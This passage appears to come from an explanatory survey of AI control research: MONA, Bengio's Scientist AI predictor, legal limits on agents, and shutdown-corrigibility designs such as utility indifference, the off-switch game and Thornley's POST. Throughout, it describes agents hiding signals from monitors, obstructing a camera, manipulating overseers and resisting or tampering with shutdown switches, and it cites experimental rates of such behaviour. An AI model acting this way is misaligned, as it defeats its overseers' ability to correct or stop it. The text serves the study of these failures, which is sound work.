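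The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that training on outcomes can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

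The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole, but agents trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, some horizons gave good performance without the agent obstructing the camera.

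The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as approval. The agent learned to use the tone of its summary to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders who noticed the hidden signal would bet that the agent would earn a high reward.

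MONA will almost always earn less reward than ordinary training, and some of that loss will be a real loss of performance. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol baffled expert players, who later judged it brilliant. An overseer who doesn't understand a move can't approve of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Developers had not yet taken the advice on monitoring in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and nobody was monitoring their written reasoning.

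MONA also does not prevent harm that an agent can do in one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that looked up the expected answers. Designers have to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and for an agent that can run whole programs with a single command, the steps may have to be very small. MONA removes an incentive for long-term scheming but does not guarantee that an agent won't scheme, because a language model could have picked up long-term aims from the text it was trained on.

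### Prediction without agency

The designers could also remove the agent and keep only its world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which generates theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. It has no goal and takes no actions. The paper proposes using it to help human scientists, to help build more advanced AI safely, and to act as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another system's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

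A predictor could still learn to steer events. Suppose a system forecasts a depot's deliveries, and its developers reward it whenever a forecast comes true. If it forecasts a quiet day, the manager sends staff home, which makes the day quiet and earns the system its reward. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore require a condition they call consequence-invariance, under which developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never select it for the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between two versions by checking which one made fewer errors in use.

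The data also need preparation. If a web page claims that a door leads to a cupboard, the claim is recorded as "the author wrote that the door leads to a cupboard", and the predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the door does lead there. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.

From these requirements and some assumptions about training, Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

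P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider need many coordinated mistakes. For example, if a harmful plan needed 20 separate false assurances that an action was safe, and a random predictor gave each one independently with a probability of 10%, only one predictor in 10²⁰ would give them all. Like Taylor's limit, theirs multiplies a small risk of harm by the strength of selection. But the designers of a quantilizer choose the multiplier, whereas Bengio and colleagues can only argue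 that theirs, C, is small because training contains no signal about consequences. They state what the data preparation has to achieve but don't give a finished method.

The main progress since 2025 is therefore a more precise argument, not yet a system that could prove it right. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, acknowledges in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the case rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the predictor, or agents built on it.

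#### Turning a predictor into an agent

The last exclusion is the most serious. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* notes that a good planning tool easily becomes an agent if someone tells it to keep finding and carrying out actions that make a goal more likely. In the depot, a few lines of code could use the predictor to estimate how many parcels each action would deliver, then send the best action to the robot. The result is the planning agent described at the start, with a better world model but the same specification problem. Competition favours this step because having people approve each action slows the system down.

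Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* also points out that a safe question-answering system doesn't by itself stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is the proposal's best answer, but other developers would have to use it. It would also be expensive. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems, which would cost far more than the $30 million LawZero started with.

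An agent might also find the guardrail's mistakes by trying many plans. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Operators could stop an agent after a few rejections, though that would also stop some agents doing legitimate work.

Despite this objection, the predictor would still be useful if it is honest, because people could ask it whether a plan would block the fire exit, even when the plan came from an agent that uses the same predictor. In an ordinary language-model agent, the same system chooses the plan and explains it. LawZero is now working on agentic versions of its predictor, so it will have to show that this advantage remains once the system has goals.

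### Legal limits

These limits all reduce performance, so a developer that drops them can gain an advantage over one that keeps them. In 2024, Michael Cohen and others proposed in *Science* that governments should set a limit for all developers. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes the proposal, which concerns agents that can plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Regulators would ban anyone from developing such an agent if its training used enough resources that it could have dangerous capabilities. The argument for a ban instead of a safety test is that a test in the real world could itself do irreversible harm, while an agent tested anywhere else might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

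The proposal doesn't set the amount of resources, and the only specific measure it suggests is computing power used in training. This is a poor measure of planning. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was far stronger with search than without it after the same training. Osogami adds that computing power used while an agent runs would also be hard to regulate, because several agents may share their results and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

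Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, an agent may take T steps if sequences of up to T − 1 steps are already known to have very low risk. Regulators would need to record only the agent's actions, which is much easier than measuring the state of the world, as the penalties for side effects require.

The rule depends on what counts as one action. Osogami assumes that developers can identify and remove any single action that is harmful in normal circumstances. That may be possible for a robot with ten movements, but a language-model agent can write a program and start it with one command, and that program can take thousands of steps. Agents can also continue one another's work. Those that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, so counting each agent's actions separately would have missed most of what they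 did together.

No law in force appears to ban an agent for planning too far ahead or acting too long without supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, exceeds this threshold at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as providing technical documentation, but may still build and sell it. The threshold applies to the model, whether a company uses it to answer single questions or to run an agent for a month. An American executive order of October 2023 also relied on training compute, but President Trump repealed it.

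## Making an agent accept correction and shutdown

An agent that optimises less may still optimise the wrong thing, so its designers also need to be able to stop it and change its objective. A fixed penalty for blocking the off switch fails once the agent has enough to gain, so researchers have looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by blocking it.

### What correction requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They set four requirements, and an agent that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to violate each of them:

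- It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. But a depot robot delivers nothing while it is off, and it may deliver less under a new objective.
- It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. But if they would switch the robot off on learning that it blocks the fire exit, hiding this means more deliveries.
- It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. But mending the switch takes time and makes a shutdown more likely.
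- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. But a helper robot without a switch may deliver more than one with a switch.

Simple programs easily meet the first requirement because they can't consider disabling the switch, talking the operator out of using it or building a helper. The requirement becomes difficult to meet when an agent can consider such actions.

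Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for ways to mislead its programmers, so they consider it inadequate to add penalties for deception and tampering. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that fall outside the written definition of deception. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

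They study shutdown as the simplest case. Suppose a robot follows its normal objective unless someone presses its shutdown switch, and from then on earns a reward for shutting down. If it expects 100 points from a day's work and shutting down earns 10, it gains by keeping people away from the switch. If shutting down earns 200, it gains by getting someone to press the switch, and it might do something alarming to make them press it. The reward has to match what the robot would otherwise have earned, and that amount changes from moment to moment.

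### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to keep the two equal, called utility indifference. Let U_N be the normal objective and U_S an objective that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

U_N if nobody presses the switch, and U_S + f if someone does, where

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

E is the agent's expectation, given the action it has chosen. The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would expect if the switch were not pressed, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f is fixed before the agent responds to the switch, shutting down is still its best response.

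Suppose again that the depot robot plans H steps ahead, that the operator may press the switch after step 5, and that blocking the switch takes two steps. If the operator presses it, the robot has earned five points for the parcels it delivered and receives another H − 5 for those it can no longer deliver. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth H points whether or not the operator presses it, while blocking it is worth H − 2. So the robot leaves the switch alone, however long its job is and however likely the operator is to press it.

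But the robot has no reason to repair the switch either. If a wire has come loose and mending it takes one step, mending it is worth H − 1 and ignoring it is worth H. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't accept any loss under its normal objective to keep shutdown working. In their example, an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site would make no effort to ensure the machinery stops when someone presses the button.

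They also found an odder failure. Suppose a lorry is equally likely to bring 100 parcels or none, and the robot can build a device that presses its own switch if the lorry is empty. Without the device, the robot expects 50 points. With it, the switch stays unpressed only when the lorry is full, so the robot expects 100 points if the switch stays unpressed and receives the same 100 if the device presses it. The robot therefore builds the device, even though the device can't change what the lorry brings. A robot that couldn't reach its switch might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever a lorry came empty, so that someone would press the switch.

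The reverse case is more worrying. If the operators tend to stop the robot just when it is doing very well by its own objective, for example when it has discovered the scanner trick, the robot gains by changing that tendency.

The compensating reward is also easy to get wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that gives the agent only the reward it would expect from the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent may still choose routes that avoid the button, or turn itself into an agent that has no button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can work under certain conditions, chiefly that the person stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and any subagents it has built, but a corrigible agent is supposed to help ensure those conditions.

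### The off-switch game

An alternative is to make the robot unsure of its objective, so that an operator who reaches for the switch gives it useful information about that objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot has a proposed action and three options. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, telling the person what it plans and letting them allow the action or switch the robot off.

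Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. The expected value of acting is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the person always judges correctly, they will stop the action when it would be harmful, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the robot defers.

A mistaken person makes deferring less attractive. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time:

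| Robot's confidence in +10 | Act | Switch off | Defer, perfect person | Defer, person errs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.88 |

With a perfect person, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its advantage over the better of the other two options is

min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

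where U is the action's worth to the person. At 99% confidence this is the smaller of 9.9 and 0.2, so the robot still defers, though it gains little by doing so. The advantage disappears only if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad.

Deferring to a person helps the agent only if the person's choice carries information about the objective. If the person pressed the switch at random, deferring would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to switching off, so on average it could never beat the better of the two. For the same reason, uncertainty about the objective makes no difference in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the agent can't learn more about its reward function and may as well use the average.

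With a person who errs 20% of the time, the robot in the example acts without asking once its confidence exceeds about 89%. Acting without asking isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their own model doesn't use a fixed error rate, but assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the robot information about their preferences. The paper reaches a similar conclusion, that if the person can err, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain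 about what the person wants.

#### When the model of the person is wrong

Whether the robot defers depends on its beliefs about the person, and designers have to supply these beliefs or a method for learning them. Carey's main objection is that a mistake in either can remove the robot's incentive to obey. Suppose the robot is 80% confident that an action is worth +10 rather than -20. If the person actually errs 2% of the time, deferring is worth 7.76 and acting is worth 4. But if the designers assume that people err 40% of the time, the robot calculates that deferring is worth only 3.2 and acts without asking.

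The list of things the person might want can also be wrong. Suppose the designers programmed the robot to assume that the company cares about either parcels or pallets, and the robot is about to stack both in front of the fire exit. The action is worth +10 under either theory. When the supervisor reaches for the switch, neither theory explains why, so the robot treats it as human error. More evidence doesn't help, because the robot gave the true explanation a probability of zero from the start.

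Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that an agent uncertain how to satisfy people will accept information about what satisfies them, but not a correction to its method of finding out. Their deliberately simple example is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

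An agent that learns its objective from people can also gain by influencing what they teach it. Holtman warns in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into amendments that remove barriers to a higher score. Uncertainty about the objective therefore seems more useful as one part of a design than as a guarantee. It makes a well-informed robot willing to heed a shutdown request, but shutdown matters most when the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may also affect how the robot interprets the request.

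### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks what kinds of agent could leave the switch alone at all. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it or try to cause them to press it. The last two options only change the probability that the button gets pressed. His first theorem assumes that the agent:

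- ranks any two prospects the same way whatever else is on offer;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows;
- doesn't mind probability moving between prospects it finds equally good;
- has transitive preferences, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C;
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

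Such an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen otherwise, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers being shut down. Either kind of tampering makes the outcome it prefers more likely.

The remaining hope is that the agent has no preference either way. The second theorem makes this unlikely for a useful agent whose preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose the depot robot can deliver between 0 and 5 parcels in either a short shift that ends with a shutdown or a long shift, and always prefers more parcels when the shifts are the same length. If it finds 3 parcels in a short shift exactly as good as 4 in a long one, it must prefer 5 in a long one to 3 in a short one. Each number of parcels in a short shift can therefore be exactly as good as at most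 one number in a long shift. So the robot can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, and it has a preference about the rest.

In practice, tampering with the button takes time and energy. The third theorem shows that this won't reliably protect the button, because an agent patient enough to give up something now for more later will sometimes also give up something now to influence a later shutdown. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, but patience also makes it useful for long tasks.

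Designers who want an agent that leaves the button alone must therefore make at least one of the conditions false. They could train the agent to dislike tampering, which would make the third condition false. Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that this dislike would be general and strong enough, because "tampering" is a complicated idea and developers can't yet predict well what an agent will learn from training.

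Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this understates how much a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The first theorem describes an agent's preferences when nobody has asked it for anything. Once people ask it to shut down, a sensible agent should think it more likely that continuing will end badly. If it also cares about people's wishes, it will no longer be indifferent between obeying and tampering, so the third condition fails without any special training. As in his objections to instrumental convergence, Thorstad concludes that only an agent that cares almost nothing about what people want would continue to a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

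This is a good reason not to infer catastrophe from the theorems alone, but it applies less well to the depot robot, which counts parcels and gives people's wishes no weight. The robot blocks its switch in the first two steps, before anyone has asked it to stop. Whether a language-model agent is more like the dog or the robot depends on its training. Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard in case that training goes wrong.

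### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in which it is shut down after the same length of time, but not between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

Lacking a preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. Someone who finds two jobs exactly equal will take whichever offers an extra £10 a year. Someone who can't rank teaching against sailing probably won't be swayed even by £1,000. A POST agent similarly doesn't rank long runs against short ones, so a better long run gives it no reason to avoid a short one. When choosing between definite runs, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

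Real choices are rarely between definite runs, because an agent can usually only make a shutdown more or less likely. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for such cases, which he calls Neutrality+. If options X and Y could both lead to the same set of lengths l, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

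where u(X | l) is how well the agent expects to do under X if its run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose the operator may stop the depot robot after 5 steps, and the robot otherwise runs for 100. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers 5 parcels if stopped and 100 if not, for a total of 105. If it spends two steps trying to block the switch, which sometimes fails, it delivers 3 or 98, for a total of 101. The robot picks the option with the higher total, so it leaves the switch alone even if blocking would cut the chance of shutdown from 50% to 0.1%.

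The rule doesn't make the robot repair a faulty switch either. If the switch still works occasionally and repairing it takes one step, the repair lowers the total from 105 to 103. Thornley acknowledges that he asks for less than Soares and colleagues, who also require repairs and correctable subagents.

*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken human override. The paper acknowledges that this argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences. Nor does it apply to agents that are uncertain of their goals, if their beliefs are well calibrated and their human overseers are rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies an agent that has to infer a person's preferences and also receives shutdown instructions. It requires that the agent's preferences about tasks and its preferences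 about shutdown not depend on each other.

#### Training for it

The training method puts an agent in the same situation many times without letting it remember its earlier choices, and reduces its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often. In round i, collecting coins worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two rounds. In the third round, the best long run earns 0.9 and the best short run earns 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random each time.

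In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on simple agents in a single grid world. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In each grid, an agent could collect coins and press a button that delayed its shutdown, which let it choose between a shorter and a longer run. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice versions of the task. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could collect in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between the two lengths with equal probability.

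| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO algorithm) | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0 |
| Grid agent (PPO algorithm) | New | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent (A2C algorithm) | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0 |
| Grid agent (A2C algorithm) | New | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0 |
| Language model | New | 1.00 | 0.97 |

An agent that chooses one length 79% of the time gets a neutrality of 0.75, so the grid agents still favoured one length. Their higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that acting partly at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

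A further test came closer to real shutdown resistance. In 100 written scenarios, the language model could influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% after the new training. This is a large improvement, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ should never have done it, and 47% is roughly what choosing at random would give. The model seems to have learned to vary its choices without learning the rule that is supposed to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested directly whether POST training leads to Neutrality+.

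#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't count the rewards an agent misses by not extending a game. In his example, the game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent presses the button every time, while a neutral agent presses it half the time. Both get full marks for usefulness, because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the longer game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time.

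He compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you'll be richer if you don't, whether or not you end up in jail. The argument leaves out the fact that paying affects whether you go to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores that its actions affect how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They say an agent that collected the most coins would have to prefer longer runs, and they want to remove that preference. Thornley argues that agents that follow Neutrality+ would still be useful, because they act roughly like people who are certain they can't affect their chance of dying. Such a person would still go to work and save for next year, but wouldn't wear a seat belt. This lack of self-protection might be acceptable in a depot robot that is cheap to replace, and designers could add a separate penalty for damage to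 the robot. It is a bigger problem in a machine that has to stay in operation to do its job, such as one that monitors a patient.

### Planning as if the switch did nothing

In Holtman's counterfactual planning, the designers give the agent an accurate world model and a second, deliberately altered one. The agent works out its best action in the altered world and performs that action in the real one. In the depot, the altered world could be one where pressing the switch has no effect. In that world, blocking the switch would take two steps and gain nothing, so the robot never does it. The real switch still works, because it cuts the power regardless of what the robot planned.

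Utility indifference gives much the same result, since Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent acts as if it believed nobody would press the switch. But the two designs differ over the lorry. The counterfactual planner plans for a world where the switch does nothing, so it has no reason to build a device that presses the switch when the lorry is empty, or to mend the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't prepare for being stopped. It might leave a trolley at the top of a ramp because it plans to be back in two steps, and the operator might press the switch before it returns.

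Another proposal is to give the agent the goal of being shut down and make useful work the way to achieve it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend a version of this. Suppose the depot robot wants only to be switched off, can't reach its own switch, and knows that the operator will press it after 100 deliveries. It then has no reason to keep itself running or to gather more resources than the job needs. If it finds a way to reach the switch, it will turn itself off, and the company will lose the robot's work for the rest of the shift.

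The weakness is the same as when shutting down earned the robot 200 points. If the robot can get switched off faster by frightening the operator than by delivering 100 parcels, it has a reason to frighten the operator. Its designers would have to make sure that misbehaviour is never the quickest way to get switched off.

Cullen and colleagues mention other variants, such as an objective that makes the agent prefer to shut down after a set period. They count only three proposals that anyone has tested experimentally, including their own. This is partly because many designs need an explicit objective or world model that designers can edit, and a language-model agent usually has neither.

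All of these designs also need a switch that only the right people can press. For a language-model agent, the switch may be a message. Biyani and colleagues found that a model that can't check who sent the message may ignore genuine requests or obey planted ones.
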